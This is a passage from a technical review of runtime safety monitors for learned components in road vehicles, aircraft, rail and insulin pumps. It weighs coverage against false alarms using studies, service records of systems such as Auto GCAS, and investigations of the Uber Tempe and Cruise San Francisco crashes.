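The false alarms look very different when counted per drive. Before updating itself, EvoEye raised at least one alarm in all 25 motorway drives that ended in a crash. But it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 drives without a crash, so only 37% of the drives with an alarm ended in one. At the junction, it raised an alarm in 98 of the 99 drives that crashed and 26 of the 33 that didn't. A monitor that stopped the car at the first alarm would have interrupted most of the safe drives.

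This also weakens the claim about early warning. On the motorway, the median first alarm came 4.2 seconds before the crash, outside the three-second window the predictor was trained to recognise. In most of those drives, the first alarm therefore fell on a frame that counted as safe, and some of these alarms may have been luck. At the junction, the median was 2.8 seconds, inside the window.

With a stricter limit of 1% of safe frames, the first version raised alarms in only 4 of the 33 safe junction drives, but it then caught 64 of the 99 crashes.

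In principle, such a loop could address the problem that Terrosi and colleagues raised. After each retraining of the driving network, the monitor could search for the new version's mistakes and learn to predict them. Cheng and colleagues kept Apollo unchanged, so they did not test this. Engineers would also have to verify the monitor again after each update, whereas they can verify a fixed monitor once.

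### From the simulator to the road

The crash rates from these studies do not apply to real traffic, because the researchers chose routes and drivers that would produce many crashes. A lower crash rate would mean far more false alarms for each crash detected. At the junction, under the stricter limit, EvoEye detected about 65% of the crashes and raised alarms in 12% of the safe drives. If one in 10,000 approaches to the junction would end in a crash, the same rates would produce about 1,900 false alarms for every crash detected.

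The AutoAgent0 tests also differed from real driving because the simulator paused while the language model chose a manoeuvre, which took a median of 4.2 seconds. A real car at 50 km/h would travel 58 metres in that time. The researchers accept that their results do not show that the system would protect a car during such a delay, and that a real car would need separate, fast safety controls. A language model could still be useful for deciding how to get past an obstacle once the car has stopped, when a delay of a few seconds matters much less.

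Perception was easier in some of the simulations, too. AutoAgent0 trained parts of its detector on about 4,350 labelled frames from CARLA, the simulator in which it was then tested. Li and colleagues took the facts for their rewritten text directly from the simulator's records. Cheng and colleagues came closer to real conditions by running Apollo's whole perception system, with its errors, on simulated sensor data. In a second, photorealistic simulator, AutoAgent0 used an unadapted detector and still raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 49% to 64%, although the ride became noticeably less comfortable.

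The mechanisms are more likely than the numbers to apply to real driving. In any car, simulated or real, coverage depends on which mistakes the driver makes, and software that can overrule a braking request will sometimes do so.

This evidence largely leaves out the drivers behind the car. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, point out in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow* that the new rules for automated vehicles focus on safety and give little weight to efficiency, yet inevitably affect traffic flow. Their example is the critical distance that UN Regulation 157 sets for automated lane changes. A monitor that requires long gaps or brakes unnecessarily also affects traffic flow. Developers can repeat the paired replays of Terrosi and colleagues for every new version of a network. But to count the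 crashes that a monitor causes, they would have to let it brake at every alarm and realistically simulate how the drivers behind react.

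## Tests and service records in aviation, rail and medicine

The US Air Force began fitting a safety monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), to its F-16s in 2014, and it has been in everyday service since. It takes control and pulls the aircraft up when a crash into the ground is imminent. Such crashes often happen because pilots pass out in a hard turn or lose their sense of which way is up. According to Air Force Magazine, these crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

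Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot, not a learned component. Its record shows that a monitor can take over at the right moment in real flying, but not that a monitor can guard against the mistakes of a neural network, which may be quite different from a pilot's. The evidence on monitors for learned components in aircraft comes from simulators and a small number of test flights.

### Waiting until the last safe moment

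Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a NASA presentation from 2009, describes the steps that the computer then repeats in flight:

1. Find the aircraft's position and motion from its existing navigation sensors.
2. Scan the map ahead and keep the highest point in each band of distance. This turns the landscape into a simple two-dimensional profile.
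3. Predict the path of a recovery that starts now. The prediction includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull-up and a straight climb.
4. Compare that path with the profile. If the path is about to touch the terrain, start the recovery.

The pilot then regains control. As in a Simplex design, the guard checks whether the backup could still save the aircraft, not how well the pilot is flying.

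Auto GCAS does not use a fixed trigger height, because the height an aircraft needs depends on how steeply it is diving. With wings level and a constant speed v, an aircraft that pulls n times the force of gravity loses

height = (v² / g) × ln((n − cos δ) / (n − 1)),

where δ is the dive angle and g is the acceleration of gravity. The table gives the result for a 5 g pull-up at 200 metres per second.

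| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up |
|---|---|
| 10° | 15 m |
| 30° | 134 m |
| 45° | 288 m |
| 90° | 910 m |

A fixed trigger would have to be set at 910 metres to cover a vertical dive, which would interrupt nearly all low-level flying. The engineers instead used the available reaction time, which is the time left before a recovery must start.

To choose the setting, test pilots flew many manoeuvres towards the ground. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that pilots don't like to get closer than about 1.5 seconds to the last moment when a pull-up would succeed. The system activates with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. In the 45-degree dive, that is 35 to 113 metres above the height at which the pull-up would just succeed. A pilot flying normally will have pulled up by then, so the system takes over only when it is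 too late for the pilot to recover unaided.

### Why false alarms shaped the design

The F-16 had six earlier warning systems for the same danger. Burns said the accident rate per flight hour had not changed with any of them. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and these systems often sounded so early that conscious pilots ignored them or switched them off.

Shapiro's 2016 Air Force article *Point of Recovery* gives three requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority. The system must first do no harm, for example by never manoeuvring beyond the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low-level missions, weapons use or close formation flying. Third, it must prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can override Auto GCAS. A monitor with 98% coverage that half the pilots switched off would protect fewer people than one with 60% coverage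 that everyone left on.

To test protection, crews in the flight tests flew toward a mountain peak in California. They simulated every run first. On smooth terrain, they started with at least four seconds of available reaction time and worked down in stages to 1.5 seconds. To check for false alarms, they flew low over varied ground. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a final flight past Death Valley and the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada.

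Shapiro reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. If those pull-ups were representative of real emergencies, the failure rate is below about 0.18%, with 95% confidence. The test pull-ups were probably easier in one respect, because the crews had planned them.

### Counting the aircraft saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The laboratory's earlier count, made when the latest confirmed save was in July 2020, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. By all three counts, the system has already saved more than the 10 lives the Air Force expected in 2016 for the remaining life of the F-16 fleet.

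Deciding what counts as a save takes judgement. The F-22 has a simpler version, which recovers the aircraft at a preset altitude without scanning the terrain. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, in 2016, 2020 and 2021, but that Lockheed Martin considers only the 2020 save definite.

The number of saves is also not enough to calculate coverage. The laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind, but checking that against the service record would require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. The programme had already had a similar problem with missing data. It had stalled in the 1990s, and when Colonel Pete Mapes reviewed the accident study in 2003, he found no flying hours in it. After adding them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft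 came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated.

### The same idea in a light aircraft

NASA has adapted ground collision avoidance for small private aircraft, which make far more landings and practice approaches. Hook, Urban and colleagues tested that version for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025).

They first built an autopilot to carry out the recoveries and simulated more than 60,000 different emergencies in a Cessna 172. The system protected the aircraft in 98.45% of them. Many of the failures happened near stalling speed in steep mountains. Recoveries that turned left succeeded less often than those that turned right (96.6% against 98.8%), and the aircraft strayed further from the software's predicted path in left turns. The guard checks only the terrain along that path.

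The researchers measured false alarms using position records from more than 8,000 flights near Los Angeles, totaling over 3,000 hours. They estimated details missing from the records, such as bank angle, and calculated when the system would have pulled up. It would have pulled up unnecessarily at least once on 34% of the flights, mostly near airports. Typical triggers were practice emergency landings and "touch-and-go" landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway and takes off again.

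The guard and the map are much the same as in the fighter. The 1.5-second habit of fighter pilots leaves a gap between normal flying and emergencies, but a Cessna on its landing approach has no such gap because it is meant to descend to the ground. The software already holds back near runways, and Hook and colleagues found that this removed many false alarms. Holding back further would remove more false alarms, but it would also remove the protection during approaches.

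A pull-up also keeps the aircraft safe only temporarily if the pilot remains unconscious. Garmin's Autoland instead lands the aircraft. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports one recorded real-world activation, which succeeded. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a system that worked only half the time would have a 50% chance of the same result.

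### Steering along the taxiway with a neural network

Taxiing is a good first test for a learned component because an aircraft on the ground can stop. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet uses a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle relative to it. A simple controller then steers the aircraft back towards the centreline.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how Boeing and the University of California, Berkeley, tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In many of the 30-second runs, the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of it. An automated search found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway. Retraining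 removed several of these failures but could not guarantee that none remained.

Collins Aerospace built a monitor for this kind of network with four sources of evidence:

- a GPS monitor, normally the preferred one, which tracks sideways position by adding up velocity readings;
- a vision monitor, which finds the painted line with conventional image processing and can also correct the GPS estimate;
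- an inertial monitor, which adds up accelerations when the other two are unavailable;
- a confidence monitor, which checks whether the camera image resembles the training data and helps decide when to resume normal speed after an intervention.

The GPS and inertial monitors drift if nothing corrects them. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second in the GPS velocity puts the position estimate off by 3 metres after a minute. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the acceleration puts the inertial estimate off by about 1.5 metres after 17 seconds. The vision monitor does not drift, but it relies on the same painted line as the network, so glare or worn paint could cause both to fail.

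The guard predicts how far off the line the aircraft will be when it stops, and the system orders normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Suppose the aircraft is 1 metre off the line, points 5 degrees away from it and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It stops 3.2 metres off the line if it brakes from 10 metres per second, but only 1.5 metres off if it brakes from 5 metres per second. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway, which are themselves hazardous. The National Academies similarly recommend that a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead slow down and move closer until it can.

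Collins Aerospace tested the monitor with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitor intervened to maintain safety in both cases. According to the project's website, Assured Autonomy, the demonstration took place on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. These examples show that the design can work, but not how often it does, because they include no figures for missed dangers or needless stops.

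### Setting the limits for a taxiing monitor

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, a 2022 paper by He, Schumann and Yu from NASA and Boeing, examines where such a monitor should trip. The researchers simulated runs from many starting positions and angles and recorded how far the aircraft strayed from the centreline. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet (9 metres), while about half did with a limit of 40 feet (12 metres). Runs that started to the left of the line did much better than those that started to the right, possibly because of the camera's position or gaps in the training data.

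These runs included poor starting positions, so the results do not represent normal taxiing. A tight limit would stop the aircraft on most of these runs, but a limit loose enough to allow for the network's errors could let the aircraft leave the runway before the monitor trips.

The monitor can also use rules about time. One rule raises an alarm if the aircraft points more than 10 degrees off course and is not back within 8 degrees about ten seconds later. This avoids alarms for brief errors, but an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second could move nearly 9 metres sideways in that time, so the rule needs a separate position limit. It also needs an independent measurement of heading, because a network that wrongly estimated the heading error as zero would satisfy the rule indefinitely.

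Automated taxiing has since been tested on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan that steered itself along a runway at a NASA site in California while engineers sent instructions from a trailer (Boeing, 2025). Pilots supervised from the controls throughout. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, confirms that the system used machine learning. The tests add evidence about the learned component, but Boeing's account mentions no automatic monitor and gives no error rates, so they don't show whether a monitor could contain it.

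### When the obstacle is another aircraft

The Air Force has also developed Auto ACAS, a companion to Auto GCAS that prevents collisions in the air. Unlike terrain and centrelines, other aircraft move, so a map cannot give their positions. A standard pull-up might lead into the other aircraft, so Auto ACAS chooses among nine manoeuvres. In the version that Air Force Magazine described, the aircraft exchanged data through pods that F-16s often carry in training and used it to coordinate their manoeuvres. The same article mentions an F-16 that hit a civilian Cessna. A monitor that depended on the pods could not have helped prevent that collision unless the Cessna had carried one too.

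Engineers then had to combine the system that avoids other aircraft with the one that avoids the ground, because a manoeuvre that prevents one kind of collision may cause the other. Each new hazard makes it harder to find a recovery action that is always safe.

A learned component adds uncertainty about how its own aircraft will behave. Cofer (2023) reports an analysis of a Boeing neural network for avoiding other aircraft. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction and were dangerously close, the network always turned away, as intended. But the analysis also found a case in which it did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance. Collins Aerospace has proposed a monitor for such a network, with a conventional avoidance program as the backup. The monitor's guarantee would depend on assumptions about how other traffic behaves, as RSS's does.

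*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) derives safety requirements for a similar case, in which neural networks fly aircraft in formation. A conventional monitor prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. The paper uses hazard analysis to identify what the monitor must do, but does not test the monitor in flight.

The best-known flights with learned controllers took place in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in 2024 that learned controllers had flown it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other. The X-62A automatically disconnects experimental software when it exceeds preset limits, and safety pilots on board could switch the software off at any time. According to DARPA, the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights.

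That result is better evidence about the learned controllers than about the automatic limits. Judging the limits would require knowing how often they tripped, how often they should have, and how often they tripped needlessly, and the announcement did not give those figures. The programme also had only 21 test flights. Even if none had involved an intervention, the true rate could still be as high as one flight in eight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same system.

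### Rail: a known track with unknown obstacles

Railways share much of what made ground collision avoidance tractable. The track is mapped, a train can't leave its route, and braking is nearly always the right response. Automatic train protection has used these advantages for decades. The European Train Control System, for example, calculates the highest speed at which a train can still stop before the end of the track it has permission to use, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds that speed.

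This rule-based monitor could supervise a learned driving program in the same way. It would catch a program that ran towards a stop signal at full speed, but not one that failed to detect a fallen tree or a car on a level crossing, because neither is on the map. The National Academies call such an environment an "open world", where new kinds of objects appear even under the conditions the system was designed for.

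A driverless train on an open line needs obstacle detection, and long braking distances make detection hard. At 160 km/h, a train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1,400 metres to stop. A freight train at 40 km/h that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs only about 120 metres, which is much closer to the range of ordinary cameras and lidar.

Mario Gleirscher, Anne Haxthausen and Jan Peleska published a design for slow, driverless freight trains in 2023. It pairs neural networks with conventional image-processing software in three two-channel modules, and a voter combines the modules' results. Using a probability model, the researchers calculated that the rate of dangerous failures could be acceptable under certain assumptions, including that the modules fail independently. Fog or darkness could break that assumption by impairing every camera at once. The design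 is a proposal, so it does not add to the service record of train protection.

### Medicine: a recovery action that takes too long

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin of a person with diabetes estimates their glucose level every few minutes, and a program adjusts an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death. A common guard stops the pump when glucose is low or when the program predicts that it soon will be. This recovery action does not take effect quickly, and the guard has no map to rely on.

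Insulin already in the body keeps working for hours after the pump stops. Suppose the glucose level is 150 milligrams per decilitre and 2 units of insulin are still active. If each unit lowers glucose by 50, the level will fall to about 50 even if the pump stops now, well below the usual limit of 70. Like the robot that is too close to the shelf to brake, this person is still safe but no longer recoverable by the pump alone, and needs to eat sugar. A guard therefore has to track active insulin, but it can't measure the next meal or bout of exercise in advance.

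Clinical trials have measured how much such monitors help. In a trial reported by Richard Bergenstal and colleagues in 2013, 247 people used glucose sensors and insulin pumps for three months. The group whose pumps stopped automatically when glucose fell below a threshold had 32% fewer episodes of low glucose at night than the group without this feature. Average glucose control was about the same, so the interruptions did little harm overall. In a 2018 trial by Gregory Forlenza and colleagues, the pump acted on a 30-minute glucose forecast, and time spent below 70 mg/dL fell by 31%.

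A reduction of about a third is valuable but far smaller than the 98% that the Air Force Research Laboratory expects of Auto GCAS. The figures are not strictly comparable, because most episodes of low glucose are mild and people in both groups could respond to them by eating. Still, the pump's recovery action is much weaker than that of an aircraft, which can pull up within seconds.

The pumps in both trials used conventional software. In 2024, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues tested a learned controller, a neural network they had trained to imitate an existing dosing algorithm. Fifteen people used each version for 20 hours. Their glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original algorithm. It was too low 2.0% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original.

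A trial that short can't reveal rare errors. A comparison-based monitor could in principle check each dose from the network against the original algorithm's dose. But the network's main advantage was that it needed about a sixth of the original's computation, and a pump that ran both would lose that advantage.

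## Road vehicles in service: published designs and crash investigations

Carmakers and robotaxi companies run learned driving software on public roads and use other software to catch its mistakes. The companies describe these checks in presentations and on their websites, usually without measurements. Government investigators report on individual crashes, sometimes timing events to a hundredth of a second.

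### Mobileye: separate channels and a vote

Mobileye builds one complete picture of the surroundings from cameras and another from radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, some of its development cars drive on cameras alone and others on radar and lidar alone. The finished product relies mainly on the camera system and uses the other to add safety. *AV safety demands true redundancy* explains that each picture passes through RSS separately, so a vehicle missing from one picture may still be included in the check on the other.

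The channels can disagree about whether to brake. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz consider a car that uses a camera, a radar and a lidar to follow another car, and they settle disagreements by majority vote. If any one sensor could trigger braking, unnecessary braking would triple, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*.

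A majority vote doesn't work when three systems put the edge of a lane in three different places. For such cases Mobileye uses a "primary" system that proposes an answer, a "guardian" that accepts or rejects it, and a "fallback" whose answer the car uses after a rejection. Suppose each of them is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, independently of the others. The final answer is wrong in three situations:

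- the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer;
- the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer, and the fallback is wrong too;
- the primary is right, but the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong.

Each has a probability of about one in a million, so the total is about three in a million. A majority vote on a yes-or-no question gives the same figure.

Mobileye also argues against feeding all the sensors into one large network. In an example that Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz constructed to show the problem, the radar and lidar signals are easy to interpret and the camera signal is hard. A network trained on all three quickly learns to copy an easy sensor. It then makes few mistakes, so few examples teach it to use the camera. If each sensor errs once in 1,000 cases, learning to use the camera takes about 1,000 times as long as it would with the camera alone.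 The example does not establish how large this effect is in a real driving network.

All these calculations assume independent failures, but Mobileye gives no measured rate of joint misses. It also does not list the RSS parameters its cars use. The public descriptions leave the logic unclear, because the website describes two channels and the presentation describes a vote among three.

BMW has published a more specific rule for its Personal Pilot L3, which lets the driver look away from the road in some motorway traffic. The main planner uses combined data from all the sensors. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the system also calculates safety constraints from each sensor channel separately, and switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates the constraints from two or more channels. An obstacle that only one channel detects can't trigger the switch,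 whether it is real or a false detection, although the main planner may still react to a real one.

### Nvidia and Mercedes: two driving programs side by side

Nvidia's driving software for the Mercedes CLA runs two programs in parallel. One is a large learned model that turns sensor data into a path. The other is a conventional program with separate steps for perception, prediction and planning. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them. The learned model drives when the evaluator rates the situation as one the model can handle with confidence, and otherwise the conventional program takes over.

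This resembles the Simplex architecture, but the switch depends on confidence in the learned model rather than on whether the backup could still keep the car safe. The system could therefore act on the learned model's mistake when confidence in the model is high. The evaluator may also check distances and speeds, but Huang did not explain how it reaches its rating or how often it rejects the learned model.

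Mercedes lists ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors for the system, but no lidar. Both programs must use these sensors, so water or dirt on a camera could affect both. How much sensor processing they share is not public. The driver must also keep watching the road, so the last recovery action depends on a person.

Nvidia presents the conventional program as part of Halos. NVIDIA (2025) also uses that name for hardware, software, tools and models used in training the network, in simulation and in the car. A buyer who knows only that a car has Halos therefore does not know what checks its path.

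### Waymo: checking the planned path

Waymo operates robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a second learned model that interprets unusual scenes from camera images. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies those paths.

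The layer does not seem to be fully separate from the model it checks. The decoder that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them, and Waymo says the model's lists of objects and road features make validation possible. If the encoder misses a cyclist, the path could fail to account for the cyclist, and the list used to check the path could omit the cyclist too. A lidar check that bypassed the encoder would avoid this problem. Waymo may well have one, but its description does not include one. The description also omits the rules a path must satisfy and what the car does when every path fails.

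### Why a fleet's crash rate doesn't measure its monitor

Waymo reports well over 100 million driverless miles, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have. This is strong evidence about the service as a whole, but there is almost nothing in it about how the validation layer performs.

Suppose robotaxis had 10 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. The learned driver might have created 10 dangerous situations and the monitor prevented none of the crashes, or it might have created 1,000 and the monitor prevented 99% of them. In the second case, Waymo depends heavily on the monitor, and a small fall in its coverage would be serious. To distinguish the two cases, Waymo would have to publish how often the monitor rejects a path and replay those situations without it, as Terrosi and colleagues did in simulation.

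Comparison with human drivers can also set too low a standard. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, point out that statistics on human driving include illegal and careless driving. They want companies to match or beat the human failure rate, eliminate unreasonable risks, and disclose which risks they consider unreasonable.

### Automatic emergency braking: the nearest field measurement

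Tens of millions of cars have a safety monitor called automatic emergency braking. Its guard uses radar, cameras or both to detect an imminent collision, and its recovery action is to brake. It supervises human drivers, so researchers can compare similar cars with and without it.

In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, used police crash records to compare cars with and without these systems. Cars with only a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars without one. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. Taken at face value, adding automatic braking prevented nearly a third of the crashes that remained after the warning, although the two groups contained different car models.

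In 2025, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found similar effects in a much larger set of cars. The reduction in such crashes was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023.

The results for pedestrians are weaker. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that automatic braking with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27%. There was no sign of a benefit on dark roads without street lights, on roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning. In the 2025 study, the reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users was only 9%.

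The first Cicchino study also found that other vehicles rear-ended cars with a warning and automatic braking 20% more often, possibly because of the system. If a group of cars would otherwise hit the vehicle ahead 100 times and be rear-ended 100 times, with the system those numbers would be 50 and 120. Crashes into the vehicle ahead would fall by 50, but the total would fall by only 30. Some of the 20 extra crashes may come from false alarms and others from necessary braking that surprised the driver behind.

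No comparable study gives a reliable false alarm rate. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of needless automatic braking, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. That is about one complaint for every 6,000 cars, but most drivers probably don't report brief false alarms to the government.

These effects may not carry over to learned drivers. Automatic braking helps people largely because they look away from the road, which software doesn't do. Software's mistakes are more likely to involve objects that are hard to recognise, and the braking system's own camera may also miss these. The coverage could then be well below 50%.

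### Tempe, 2018: late recognition and weak braking

Crash investigations can establish that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens, because drives on which a monitor works leave no crash to investigate. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the company's test cars had already driven the same route about 50,000 times.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed a crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road at night, away from any crossing. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h, with an operator behind the wheel. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

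| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
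| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Every time an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software therefore predicted the pedestrian's path incorrectly, even though the lidar kept detecting her. A guard can calculate that an object is crossing the road without classifying it, using only two positions and the time between them. Uber later changed the software to keep the earlier positions.

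The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the danger or find another path, or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the crash within fixed limits of 7 metres per second squared on deceleration and 5 metres per second cubed on how quickly deceleration could increase. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It had no rule for braking hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

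A rough calculation suggests that the limits mattered more than the suppression, which has attracted much of the attention. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. The table leaves out the time the brakes needed to respond.

| Response at 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
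| No suppression, original limits | About 56 km/h |
| No suppression, braking builds up four times as fast | About 37 km/h |
| Immediate braking at 9 m/s², which police found the car could achieve | Stops just short |

Under the original limits, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, longer than the time left. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce an impact, and raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

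The Volvo came from the factory with another monitor, an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber's installation switched it off whenever the automated driving system was on. Both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between their commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 variations, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds later than that, so most of the difference came from the recovery action. Slowing the car also gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed for which Volvo specified pedestrian detection. In a physical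 re-creation of the scene by Thatcham Research, a British test centre, the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

All the tests recreate the same crash, so neither result is an estimate of coverage. The results do show that the car had a usable second monitor. After the crash, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority, and left the factory system on.

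Uber relied on the operator, the last safeguard, to perform the recovery action. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The board named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact. Uber's own records could have revealed that operators were not watching the road.

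### San Francisco, 2023: a recovery action that did harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses two reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. Both reports are partly redacted, and Koopman recommends assuming that they show the company in the best possible light.

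While the pedestrian was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h because a learned predictor forecast that she would be clear of the lane when it arrived. She crossed that lane but was then blocked by oncoming traffic and stood in the next one. The software then predicted paths for her and another car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for how a collision between two other road users might affect the Cruise car's own lane.

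The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. The car's collision checker predicted the impact 0.41 seconds before it happened, and the command to brake came 0.25 seconds before. By then more than half the available time had passed, and the car hit her at 30 km/h. The software had mostly lost track of her as a pedestrian, but it detected occupied space ahead, which was enough to trigger an emergency stop. This part of the design therefore did not depend on classifying her correctly.

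The car stopped with her underneath, then started to pull over a twentieth of a second later, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Leaving a traffic lane is sensible after a minor side impact, but the collision detection software had wrongly identified this collision as one.

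Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports the engineering consultancy Exponent's finding that the car incorrectly determined the woman's location, which part of the car had hit her, and its own location. The second stage of the recovery, moving again, depended on all three, but the car did not need this information to stop and would not have needed it to stay stopped.

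A much simpler check, for wheel slip, ended the manoeuvre. Her body held the car back, one of the front wheels spun, and the slip triggered a degraded mode that gradually stopped the car. The pull-over could otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. The check detected that the car was not moving as commanded, although it could not identify a trapped person. A ModelPlex monitor similarly checks whether a machine still fits its model.

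Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them, and suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the faster response. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay still in the same situation.

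The same document gives broader figures that most case reports lack. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these conflicts ended in a collision and three in an injury. In most of the conflicts, the learned driver may have slowed down without the monitor, or the pedestrian may have stepped back, so these figures do not show that the monitor had a coverage of 99.6%.

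### Leaving the envelope without a collision

A monitor that checks distances would not have detected several recent failures, because no collision was imminent. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after cars in San Francisco and Phoenix entered closed sections of freeway. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

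RSS classes an empty closed lane as safe because there is no traffic in it. A map helps only if someone updates it when the cones go out. Otherwise, to keep the car out of the lane, a guard has to recognise cones, signs and barriers, which normally means relying on learned perception again.

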